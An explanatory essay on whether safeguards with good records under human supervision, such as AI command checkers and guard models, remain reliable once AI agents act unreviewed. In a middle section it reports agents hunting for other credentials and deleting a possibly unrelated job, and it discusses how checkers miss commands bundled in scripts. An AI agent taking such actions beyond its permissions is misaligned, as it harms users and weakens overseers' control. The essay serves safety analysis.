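# Reusing safeguards whose track record was earned under human supervision

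## What does it mean for a safeguard to have a track record?

A safeguard is a component meant to prevent or limit harm. Chemical plants, cars and computer systems all contain safeguards, and the people responsible for them often judge a safeguard by its track record, which is how long it has been in service and how much went wrong in that time. People were usually working alongside the safeguard while it built up that record, for example by driving the car or reading commands before a computer ran them.

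Companies now give a growing share of work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. An agent can work for hours while nobody reviews what it does. A company that wants protection against an agent's mistakes will naturally use safeguards that it already owns and trusts because of their track record.

The chemical industry defines "safeguard" more broadly. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* includes anything that breaks the sequence from a first mishap to harm, or makes the harm less severe, whether it is equipment or a human action. By that definition, an alert night-shift operator is a safeguard too. Keeping the word for the technical component is clearer, because the difficulty with track records is separating the component's contribution from the operator's.

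A chat content filter is a simple example. It labels a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 works this way. It is a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies another model's inputs, outputs or actions. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) contrasts Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and responses, with guard models that monitor what an agent does. The latter take the agent's task and its trajectory so far (the full sequence of its steps, including tool calls and their results) and return a safety judgment.

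A command checker examines each command, such as one to delete a folder or send a file to another machine, and allows or blocks it before the computer runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes one for Claude Code, a coding agent. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files or searching text. Edits inside the project's folder also pass, since the user can undo them. Everything else, including most commands, goes to a classifier model, whose block rules cover actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off the logs that would let someone notice a problem.

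The last example, automatic emergency braking, does not involve a language model. It uses sensors to detect that a car is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how the system then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too weakly.

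### Demands, misses and false alarms

Most of the time, a safeguard doesn't need to act. Nearly all messages are harmless, and a driver can go years without a near-collision. Engineers call an occasion when the safeguard should act a "demand". How good a safeguard is depends on how it handles demands and how much of a nuisance it is the rest of the time.

That gives two numbers. The miss rate is the share of demands on which the safeguard fails to act, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Software papers usually call them the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Medicine instead uses sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, defines sensitivity as the probability that a test is positive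 for patients who have the condition.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports both a miss rate and a false alarm rate for Llama Guard 3. The filter flagged 85% of a curated set of violations, so it missed 15%, and it blocked 9% of the harmless cases. The two rates have different denominators, so a filter with a 9% false alarm rate would block 90,000 of a million harmless messages, however few dangerous ones there were to catch.

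Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. A filter that blocks every message has a miss rate of zero, but it is unusable because it blocks every harmless message too. Anthropic's command checker balances the two rates with a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous commands through.

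Track records rarely come in the form of a miss rate. What a company can normally say about its safeguard is something like "two incidents in a million uses", and that is a different statement from "it misses few of its demands". The engineering standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems, connects the two. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces it, the average probability of failure on demand equals the rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands. Turned round, and provided nothing else steps in to prevent the harm:

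incidents = demands × miss rate

A safeguard can have few incidents because it rarely misses or because it faces few demands. Suppose a homework-help site runs a content filter over a million messages, of which four are dangerous, and the filter misses two. That is only two incidents in a million uses, even though the filter misses half the dangerous messages. Now suppose a public chatbot receives 20,000 dangerous messages in every million, and its filter misses one in a thousand of them. The chatbot has 20 incidents in a million uses, ten times as many as the homework site, so someone choosing a filter by incidents per use would pick the worse one. If the homework site had received no dangerous messages, it would have had no incidents even with the filter switched off.

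The standard uses two different measures, depending on how often demands occur. According to Electropedia, the standards body's online vocabulary, a system is in "low demand mode" if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the periodic tests for hidden faults. Engineers then rate it by its average probability of failing on demand. If demands come more often, Omron explains, they rate it by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The same equipment can therefore change category without being altered if demands on it become more frequent.

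### Before, after or beside a person

How many demands reach a safeguard, and which ones, depends a good deal on where it sits relative to the people in the system.

A safeguard can sort cases for a person to review. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) describes how GitHub's coding assistant now does this. When Copilot asks to run a command or open a web address, a language model evaluates the request. Requests it classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the others wait for the user. The user can catch a dangerous command that the model holds back, but not one that it wrongly classifies as clearly safe, because that command never appears on the user's screen.

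A safeguard can also be a backstop, meant to act when another protection, here usually a person, has failed. The glossary of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, illustrates the idea with a parachute jump. The reserve parachute matters only if the main one fails, and the jumper comes to harm only if both fail. A skydiver who has carried the same reserve on a thousand jumps may never have opened it, so those jumps provide a lot of evidence about the main parachute and very little about the reserve. Emergency braking in a car is also a backstop. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) classes it as a safety shutdown system that backs up a human operator.

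A safeguard can also warn a person who is expected to act. The emergency braking systems that NHTSA describes include a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. The warning does not slow the car, so the driver has to brake. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes automatically. One car can thus have both a warning and an automatic backstop, using the same sensors.

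Breast cancer screening shows the positions unusually clearly because hospitals have tried similar software in all of them. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies and sorted them by where the AI was used in the reading process. In some, the AI triaged the X-ray images, which determined how many radiologists, if any, would read each one. In others, it replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read every image, or it displayed marks on the image while the radiologist was reading.

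de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, placed one AI tool after the radiologists in a Scottish screening service. Two people read each woman's images without seeing the AI's output. When the tool recommended recalling a woman for further tests and the readers had not, the case went back for another human review. There were 1,345 such cases among 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Live in this position, the tool added 6% to the reading work. The same study simulated it as a substitute for the second reader in cases where it agreed with the first, and there, at a different threshold setting, it would have cut the reading work by as much as 44%. A buyer who asked how well the tool performs would have to say in which position.

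The FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images says that clinical performance may depend on timing, among other factors, and recommends testing the software the way it is intended to be used. If radiologists will consult the software after their own reading, radiologists in the test see its marks only once they have finished, but if they will use it while reading, the marks are available throughout.

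### What changes when an AI agent takes over

A safeguard is in a supervised role when people operate the system or review its actions, and in an autonomous role when an AI agent acts and no person reviews each action. A safeguard can move from one role to the other without any change to its code, but the conditions around it change a good deal.

As the number of actions grows, people consider a smaller share of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to the rest of the machine. The other 720 reached outside it. Previously, each of those would have waited for the user's permission, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven.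 After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to carry on, so a person had to decide on only three of the 10,000 actions.

It is fast becoming normal for a second model to review an agent's actions in the user's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in this mode by default, according to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*.

Speed matters as well as number. Someone who types commands by hand pauses to look at the results and sometimes notices that something is wrong. An agent can go straight to the next step, so if a safeguard misses a destructive command, the agent may have run a dozen more before anybody looks.

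The errors are of a different kind, too. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would have approved. It may misjudge how much an action will affect. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Some of the examples Anthropic adapted from its incident log would look odd coming from an employee. One agent that couldn't log in to a system began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work, whereas an engineer would usually ask a colleague for access. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

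Blocked agents also tend to try again. When Anthropic's checker refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path. The session stops only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, so a single bad plan can produce several demands, each worded a little differently.

Engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. Every track record is earned under a particular operational profile, and introducing an agent changes that profile.

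A record earned under human supervision might have had a great deal of human attention behind it or hardly any. Software from before these automatic reviewers asked for permission constantly, and people mostly gave it. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report a week of data from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had turned the prompts off from the start. The high approval rate could mean that almost every request was fine, or that people had stopped reading them.

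### A command checker that loses its reviewer

Suppose a company's engineers maintain its servers by writing commands. A human reviewer reads each command and rejects any that look dangerous. An automatic checker backs up the reviewer by blocking any approved commands it classifies as dangerous, and the servers run the rest. After years with very few incidents, the company comes to consider the checker reliable.

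Then the company gives the maintenance work to an AI agent. The agent writes far more commands than the reviewer could read, so the company removes the reviewer and leaves the checker, with its code unchanged, to screen the agent's commands alone.

The checker did run for years with few incidents, but the reviewer always reviewed commands before they reached it, so it takes some arithmetic to work out how much of the record is the checker's own. The engineers may also have prevented some hazards from arising, an effect that the safety engineer Philip Koopman calls the human filter. How much evidence, if any, does a record earned in the supervised role provide that the checker will stop an agent's dangerous commands in the autonomous role?

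## How much of the record belongs to the safeguard?

Before a command damages the company's servers, an engineer has to propose it, the reviewer has to approve it and the checker has to let it run. Call any command that would do harm if it ran a hazardous proposal. The checker never sees the hazardous proposals that the reviewer rejects, so

demands on the checker = hazardous proposals × share the reviewer misses

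Incidents are demands times the miss rate, which gives

incidents = hazardous proposals × share the reviewer misses × share the checker misses among those the reviewer missed

The main problem is in the last few words, which restrict the miss rate to commands that had already got past a person. The checker's miss rate on all hazardous proposals could be quite different.

Suppose the engineers propose 1,000,000 commands in a year and 200 of them are hazardous. The reviewer stops 190 and so misses 5%. The other ten reach the checker, which stops nine and misses 10%. One command does damage:

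200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1

The company's record is therefore one incident in a million commands. The reviewer stopped 190 of the 199 hazardous proposals that caused no incident, and the checker stopped the other nine.

Process engineers routinely do this kind of multiplication in layers-of-protection analysis. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) works through a case in which an operator's intervention counts as one layer that fails one time in ten, and the probability of an accident is one in ten million. Without the operator, and with nothing else changed, the probability rises to one in a million.

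### Taking the reviewer away

Now suppose the AI agent takes over, carries out 10,000,000 actions in a year, and proposes hazardous ones at the same rate as the engineers did. That makes 2,000 hazardous proposals, and with no reviewer, all of them reach the checker. If the checker still misses 10%, the company has 200 incidents.

Part of the increase comes from the agent doing ten times as much work. But the incident rate has also risen, from one to 20 per million actions, because the reviewer is gone. The reviewer let through only 5% of hazardous proposals, so without the reviewer the checker faces 20 times as many per action.

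The forecast of 200 is also very uncertain, because the 10% miss rate comes from ten demands, the only commands out of a million that tested the checker. A checker with a true miss rate of 44.5% would still miss at most one of ten demands about one time in 40, and a checker with a true miss rate of 0.25% would miss at least one of ten about as often. Those rates are the ends of the usual 95% interval, which gives a range of 5 to 890 incidents for the agent's year.

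### One incident, several explanations

The company may well not know how many hazardous proposals the reviewer stopped, though we have assumed so far that it does. An engineer whose command is rejected will often just write a better one, and nobody counts the first attempt. If the company has only its incident count, all of the following histories are consistent with it.

| Reviewer stops | Checker stops | Incidents in the supervised year | Forecast for the agent's year |
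|---|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 200 |
| 199 of 200 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0 of 200 | 199 of 200 | 1 | 10 |

In the middle row, the checker is useless and all the protection came from an excellent reviewer. In the bottom row, the reviewer approved everything and the checker was excellent. (The forecasts assume that the checker does as well on all hazardous proposals as on those the reviewer missed.) It is also possible that the engineers proposed only one hazardous command all year and both protections missed it.

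Statisticians call this an identification problem. The incident count determines only the product of the three factors, so more of the same data can't separate them. After ten years at one incident a year, the company would have a better estimate of the product but still couldn't tell the middle row from the bottom one.

Reviewers' own estimates of how much they catch are a poor substitute for counting what they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

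Even good counts of what the checker and the reviewer each stopped can mislead, because they depend on which went first. If the company had put the checker in front of the reviewer, the checker would have stopped every command that both could recognise, and the reviewer would have seemed to contribute less. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied several monitors in sequence to a vision system for landing aircraft. One monitor rejects images corrupted by things like fog or noise, and another looks for images on which the vision model itself would go wrong. The second monitor's contribution seemed negligible beside the first's. The second was also weaker on corrupted images, so order doesn't fully explain the result. But a small count for a safeguard late in the sequence is weak evidence that it can't stop more.

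### Easy cases, hard cases and repairs

Suppose again that the company has full counts for the reviewer and that the checker's miss rate is exactly one in ten. The forecast of 200 can still be too high or too low, because some hazardous proposals are harder to recognise than others.

Suppose 180 of the 200 are blatant to a human reader and 20 are subtle. The reviewer misses five of each kind. The checker receives those ten and misses one. How many of the other 190 it would miss depends on which kind it is worse at catching.

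| Where the checker's misses fall | Miss rate on what the reviewer missed | Miss rate on all hazardous proposals | Forecast for the agent's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only among subtle commands | 10% | 2% | 40 |
| Evenly across both kinds | 10% | 10% | 200 |
| Only among blatant commands | 10% | 18% | 360 |

In the top row, the reviewer removes the easy commands. The checker would have caught every blatant one, but few reached it, so its record comes from an unusually hard selection and makes it look five times worse than it is.

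The commands in the bottom row are blatant to a person, but a checker can still miss them. For example, a command to delete a folder can look ordinary but name the folder of the company's largest customer. Any reviewer would spot the problem, but a checker with no information about the customers would not. The reviewer catches nearly all such commands, so the checker's misses hardly affect the record.

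People can also make a checker look better after it has acted, by repairing its misses. Suppose the checker missed four of its ten demands, but engineers noticed three of those misses within minutes and restored the files from a backup before anyone lost work. The incident log still contains one incident, but the true miss rate is 40%, and the forecast for the agent's year is 800. The formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the share of the checker's misses that nobody repairs in time. That factor could be close to one for an agent working unattended.

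Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, studied the general case of a main component watched by a checker. They showed that multiplying the average failure rate by the average detection rate leaves out a term for how the two vary together. The sign of this term isn't known in advance, so the product can't safely be used as either an upper or a lower bound.

### Shared blind spots

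The missing term has a fairly intuitive meaning. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They treated reader and tool as two protections that back each other up. If the two look for suspicious features separately, then

share both miss = reader's miss rate × tool's miss rate + covariance

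The covariance measures whether the X-rays that are hard for the reader also tend to be hard for the tool. If they do, the covariance is positive, and both miss the same cancer more often than the product of their miss rates. If each is good where the other is weak, the covariance is negative, and both miss the same cancer less often than that.

The same equation applies to the command checker. One proposal in 200, or 0.5%, got past both protections. When the checker's misses fall only among subtle commands, the product of the two miss rates is 5% × 2% = 0.1%, so the covariance is +0.4 percentage points. When they fall only among blatant commands, the product is 5% × 18% = 0.9%, so the covariance is −0.4 points.

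Neither protection needs to influence the other for this to happen. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) explain this with the example of a nuclear reactor that has two separate protection systems. On any one type of demand, the two may fail independently. But some types need more equipment to work than others and are harder for both systems. If one system fails, the demand was probably of a hard type, so the other is more likely to fail too. To claim independence, an engineer essentially has to show that, for at least one of the systems, all demands are equally difficult. This is unlikely to be true of a tired reviewer or a language model.

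Recent breast cancer data show how large the effect can be. In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran an AI tool on the mammograms of 454 women who had developed a second cancer and compared its results with the radiologists' original readings.

| | AI detected | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist detected | 205 | 38 | 243 |
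| Radiologist missed | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The AI missed 40% of all the cancers. If its misses had been independent of the radiologists', the two would have missed about 85 of the same cancers, but they actually missed 145. Some of the cancers weren't visible on a mammogram, which explains part of the overlap.

If this AI had been used only as a backstop, on the mammograms that the radiologist had passed as clear, it would have missed 145 of 211 cancers (69%), and its owner would have thought it a much worse detector than it is. The top row of the command example shows the same effect, but the figures here come from real patients.

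Adding a second safeguard helps little if it shares the first one's blind spots, because the pair's joint miss rate then approaches that of one checker alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about code that one AI model writes and a related model reviews. For a company removing the first safeguard, the same overlap means that the backstop's old record understates how well it will work alone. The dangerous case for that company is one where the person and the machine complemented each other well, because much of their excellent joint record then depended on the person.

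If people and machines always found the same cases hard, the company's error would at least be on the cautious side. Some evidence suggests that they tend to. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers examined 60 cancers. They called a cancer easy if fewer than half the readers missed it when working without the tool. The tool correctly marked 82% of the easy cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

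But the overlap is never complete. In data from Jung and colleagues, the AI missed 38 cancers that radiologists had found, and these misses were more common in women who had had breast-conserving surgery. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those the human readers missed. In mammography, the AI and the radiologist also see the same image. A reviewer of server commands may know things about the company that are not in the command, so I would expect the reviewer and the checker to miss different things more often, which would make the checker's record more flattering.

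### When the tool changes the person

The equation above treats the person's miss rate as fixed, but it may not be. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, give the example of an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. That operator might have noticed the danger without the computer.

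Strigini and colleagues therefore built another model for readers who see the tool's marks while they examine the X-ray. It uses two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers the tool marked and one for cancers it didn't. In their invented but realistic example, readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the tool has marked them and 18% when it hasn't. They miss 40% of difficult cancers when the tool has marked them and 90% when it hasn't. If there are nine easy cancers for every difficult one, reader and tool together miss 18.9% of all cancers.

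Making the tool ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers that figure only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, which are far rarer, lowers it to 17.1%. The tool's contribution depends on how often readers catch the cancers it misses.

A wide gap between the reader's two miss rates could mean that the reader relies on the marks. It could also appear when the marks have no effect, if some cancers in the group are easy for both the reader and the marking tool and others are hard for both. Strigini and colleagues warn that only a more detailed analysis, and possibly a larger trial, could distinguish these explanations.

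The trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed does help, because every reader examined every case both with and without the tool. With it, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, but the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The original analysis had reported no significant average effect. The exact figures are uncertain, because the second group was very small and the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data.

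### When somebody else proposes the commands

The forecast of 200 incidents also assumed that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes as the engineers, in the same proportions. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested that kind of assumption with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate safety monitor braked if it detected an imminent collision. The monitor stayed the same while the network was trained further.

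In ordinary traffic, one version of the driving network would have crashed 0.50 times per kilometre on its own, and the monitor prevented 76% of those crashes. A later version would have crashed only 0.29 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented just 57% of those crashes. The later version had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. Averaged over four levels of traffic with the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often with the later version than with the earlier one, 0.174 times per kilometre against 0.154. Applying the monitor's earlier success rate to the later version would have given a forecast of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

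These were very bad drivers, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. The result is still awkward for the company, because switching from engineers to an AI agent is a bigger change than some extra training.

Sometimes a miss rate carries over. Popov and Strigini describe engineers who expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, to see how well it detects the resulting errors. If the radiation has the same mix of types and hits the same places, the same kinds of errors occur more often, so the measured detection rate should hold. An agent that made the same kinds of mistakes as human engineers, but ten times as many, would be a similar case.

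### Logs that would separate the two shares

The company can find out much of what it needs without waiting for more incidents, provided that it keeps the right logs:

- every command as the engineer first proposed it, including those that the reviewer rejected, with the reviewer's decision
- the checker's verdict on all of those commands, and whether the reviewer saw it before deciding
- every override, showing who overruled whom
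- every restored backup, cancelled job or other repair, matched to the command that made it necessary
- the results of an independent check on a sample of the commands that both let through

The checker's results on the rejected commands are the data most likely to be missing, because those 190 commands never reached it in the supervised role. But the company can run the checker over them afterwards without executing anything. If it fails to block 19, then with the one miss in ordinary service it has 20 misses in 200 demands. The estimated miss rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to roughly 6% to 15%, and the forecast for the agent's year narrows to between about 120 and 300 incidents. The company would also learn which kinds of command the checker misses.

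Terrosi and colleagues used recordings for a similar reason. They drove each route without the monitor, recorded the driver's actions, and replayed them with the monitor on. Driving the route again with it on would not have worked, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the original hazard. The same problem arises with commands, since an engineer whose command fails will type something different next. So the checker needs to be given each old command with the information the checker would have had at the time.

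Overrides matter because a bad outcome can occur even when the machine was right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the human second reader missed 45 cancers. In 13 of those cases, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer but the reader dismissed the flag.

The independent check takes the most resources. Jung and colleagues could only count the 145 cancers that both the radiologist and the AI had missed because another examination, such as ultrasound or MRI, had found them. A hazardous command that gets past both protections and does no visible damage won't appear in either protection's count of stopped commands or in the list of incidents. Unless somebody looks for such commands, the company will underestimate both miss rates.

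## What did the people do that the record leaves out?

Even complete logs of this kind contain only the commands that somebody proposed. The company can run its checker on the 190 commands that the reviewer rejected, but not on the commands that experienced engineers know better than to write, which an AI agent might write.

### Situations that people avoid

Koopman, Kane and Black call this effect the human filter. They were writing about self-driving vehicles, whose developers often want to reuse parts that have a long history in ordinary cars. Human drivers strongly influence the situations in which those parts are used, so the history may leave out some of a part's intended functions or come mainly from fairly safe conditions. It will also contain few examples of failures that are rare with a human driver, even if they would be common without one.

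Their example is a hypothetical emergency brake that has trouble with obstacles in tight curves. If human drivers habitually slow down for such curves, they rarely need the brake there, and the historical data don't show the problem. An autonomous vehicle might instead take the curve as fast as its tyres allow, come upon a stopped car and need the brake where it works badly.

The error could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the brake misses 1% of demands on straighter roads and 60% in tight curves. If only five of every 1,000 demands occur in tight curves when humans drive, the brake misses about 13 of the 1,000, or 1.3%. If 300 of every 1,000 demands occur in tight curves in the autonomous vehicle, the same brake misses 187, or 18.7%.

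The drivers in this example would slow down just the same in a car without the brake, so asking them how they help it would reveal nothing.

Crash statistics also leave out the driving that people do safely. A developer might test an autonomous vehicle on the situations in which human drivers most often crash. Koopman, Kane and Black object that the vehicle could handle all of these perfectly and still fail often in ordinary situations that people manage safely.

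A hypothetical brake can show that a track record may hide a weakness, but not how often real records do. Terrosi and colleagues' study of a simulated car is some evidence that the effect can be substantial, since their monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the driving network's behavior changed.

The command checker could easily have a weakness that the engineers' habits kept out of its record. Suppose it judges a command by its text and doesn't examine the contents of script files. The engineers type risky steps one at a time so they can look at the output in between, whereas the agent puts them all into a script and runs it with a single command. If a quarter of the agent's 2,000 hazardous proposals arrive in scripts, and the checker misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the company will have 600 incidents instead of 200. Replaying the old rejected commands would still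 produce a forecast of 200, because none of them was a script.

### Components designed with a driver in mind

People can also influence how good a component is in the first place. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could control the outcome ("controllability"). A potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving requires the strictest integrity level, D, if drivers would generally struggle to keep control, but only level B if nearly all of them could manage.

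*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), an excerpt from the same paper as the human filter, discusses what happens to such ratings when there is no longer a driver. Koopman, Kane and Black list things that designers have expected drivers to do, and have experienced some of them themselves. Drivers press hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, pump the brakes themselves when the anti-lock system times out after heavy use on a slippery road, and stop the car by starlight if the lights fail at speed.

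An autonomous vehicle has to be able to do all of this itself, or the old ratings no longer hold. But a team that adds self-driving equipment to somebody else's car may not have access to the analysis behind the ratings, and then has to guess at the assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend obtaining the assumptions or reverse-engineering them. If the team can do neither, they recommend analysing how each component could fail and treating defects reported on comparable production cars as possible, such as a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction of travel.

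The company's checker may rest on the same kind of assumption. Suppose its developers wanted at most one incident a year and knew that the reviewer would let through about ten hazardous commands in that time. A miss rate of 10% would have met the target, and further work on the checker would have looked like a waste of money. With no reviewer and an agent that proposes 2,000 hazardous commands a year, the checker would need a miss rate of 0.05%, 200 times lower, to meet the same target. In that case the old record may be accurate, and the checker may have worked as its developers intended, but they designed it to handle only about ten hazardous commands a year.

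### Help that leaves no trace

People do at least four things for a safeguard that its record doesn't normally show:

- They avoid situations that could go wrong. An engineer who isn't sure what a cleanup script will delete tries it on a spare machine first.
- They supply context. A reviewer holds back a routine restart because the finance team is closing its accounts that afternoon, which nobody could have learned from the command.
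- They repair failures before any harm occurs. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study of automation in airliners, retell a report of an aircraft that turned the wrong way over a checkpoint while the automatic system was steering. It had turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot took action. No accident followed, so accident statistics would count the flight as a success.
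- They stop after the first odd result. An engineer who expects a command to match 40 files and sees 40,000 doesn't run the next one.

The last of these matters because agents work in long sequences. Suppose a misguided plan consists of twelve hazardous commands, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. An engineer who realises after the first command that the plan is wrong relies on the checker once, so the chance of harm is 10%. An agent that carries on relies on it twelve times, and the chance that at least one command gets through is 72%. Halting the session after three refusals in a row, as Claude Code does, would reduce this to 27%, still nearly three times the engineer's figure.

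Listing all such contributions is hard. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, argue that engineers too often treat operators as machines for following procedures, when following a real procedure takes considerable interpretation and judgement. They also doubt that engineers understand very well what operators currently do. Their example is the paper strips air traffic controllers use to track flights. One experiment found few problems when controllers worked without the strips for a short time, but a later study of controllers at work found a variety of longer-term uses that the experiment had not addressed.

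### People who lean on the backstop

The people described so far have been careful. Many studies describe people who are supposed to be supervising a machine but aren't really doing so, and these studies suggest a quite different reading of the same record.

In 1980, Wiener and Curry listed as an open research question when operators rely on warning systems as their primary protection instead of as a backup, and whether that is sound. They also thought that a moderately reliable machine might be worse for supervision than a very unreliable one. People who expect constant malfunctions get good at handling them, but a machine that fails only occasionally seems highly reliable, and its operator may not cope when it does fail.

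They describe the 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami. The crew had put the plane on autopilot while they investigated a landing-gear light that hadn't come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the plane began a slow descent. Judging by the staffing plan, several people were supervising the autopilot, but none of them noticed that the plane was losing height, even though an altitude alert chimed and the instruments were all working.

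*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this keeps happening. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't monitor equipment effectively if it has been running acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check them as they happen.

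If Bainbridge is right, a good record weakens the supervision that helped produce it. The reviewer of commands may have read every line in the first year and hardly any by the fifth, in which case the later years would be better evidence of how the checker performs alone.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental evidence on complacency, which it defines as poor monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. The review found both in experts as well as novices. It also found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two resulting errors. A person may fail to act because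 the machine gave no alert, or may follow the machine when it is wrong. The first error matters most for a backstop's record.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two laboratory experiments on how well people catch malfunctions that an automatic system misses. Volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while the system monitored the engine. They caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. But volunteers who only had to monitor the engine caught nearly all of them, which suggests that a reviewer with no other duties might stay fairly alert.

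In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response, and the others had only the instruments, which were always correct. When the aid failed to prompt them about an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

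Both experiments used simulations in which failures were much more common than they would be in a well-run company. The results probably overstate how well supervisors would do in practice, since it is harder to stay alert for rarer failures. But the supervisors may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because nobody could lose a job or a life in the simulations.

Professionals' own accounts suggest that they do supervise automation, but inconsistently. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, asked 276 US airline pilots how often they deliberately check the automation mode after a runway change forces them to reprogram the flight computer. While 54% said at least 86% of the time, about one in seven said less than half the time. Pilots may also remember checking more often than they did.

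Drivers have less training and seem to do worse. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. NHTSA later examined nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes and concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones.

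People overseeing AI agents can also end up only partly supervising them. The participants in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* made generic checks, which would leave log entries much like a careful reviewer's.

People don't always rely on the machine. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators with a computer aid made all the decisions themselves. They performed worse with the aid than without it, because checking it added to their workload.

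### Guards who count on each other

The same thing can happen without automation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could backfire. One reason is that each guard may shirk because the others are there.

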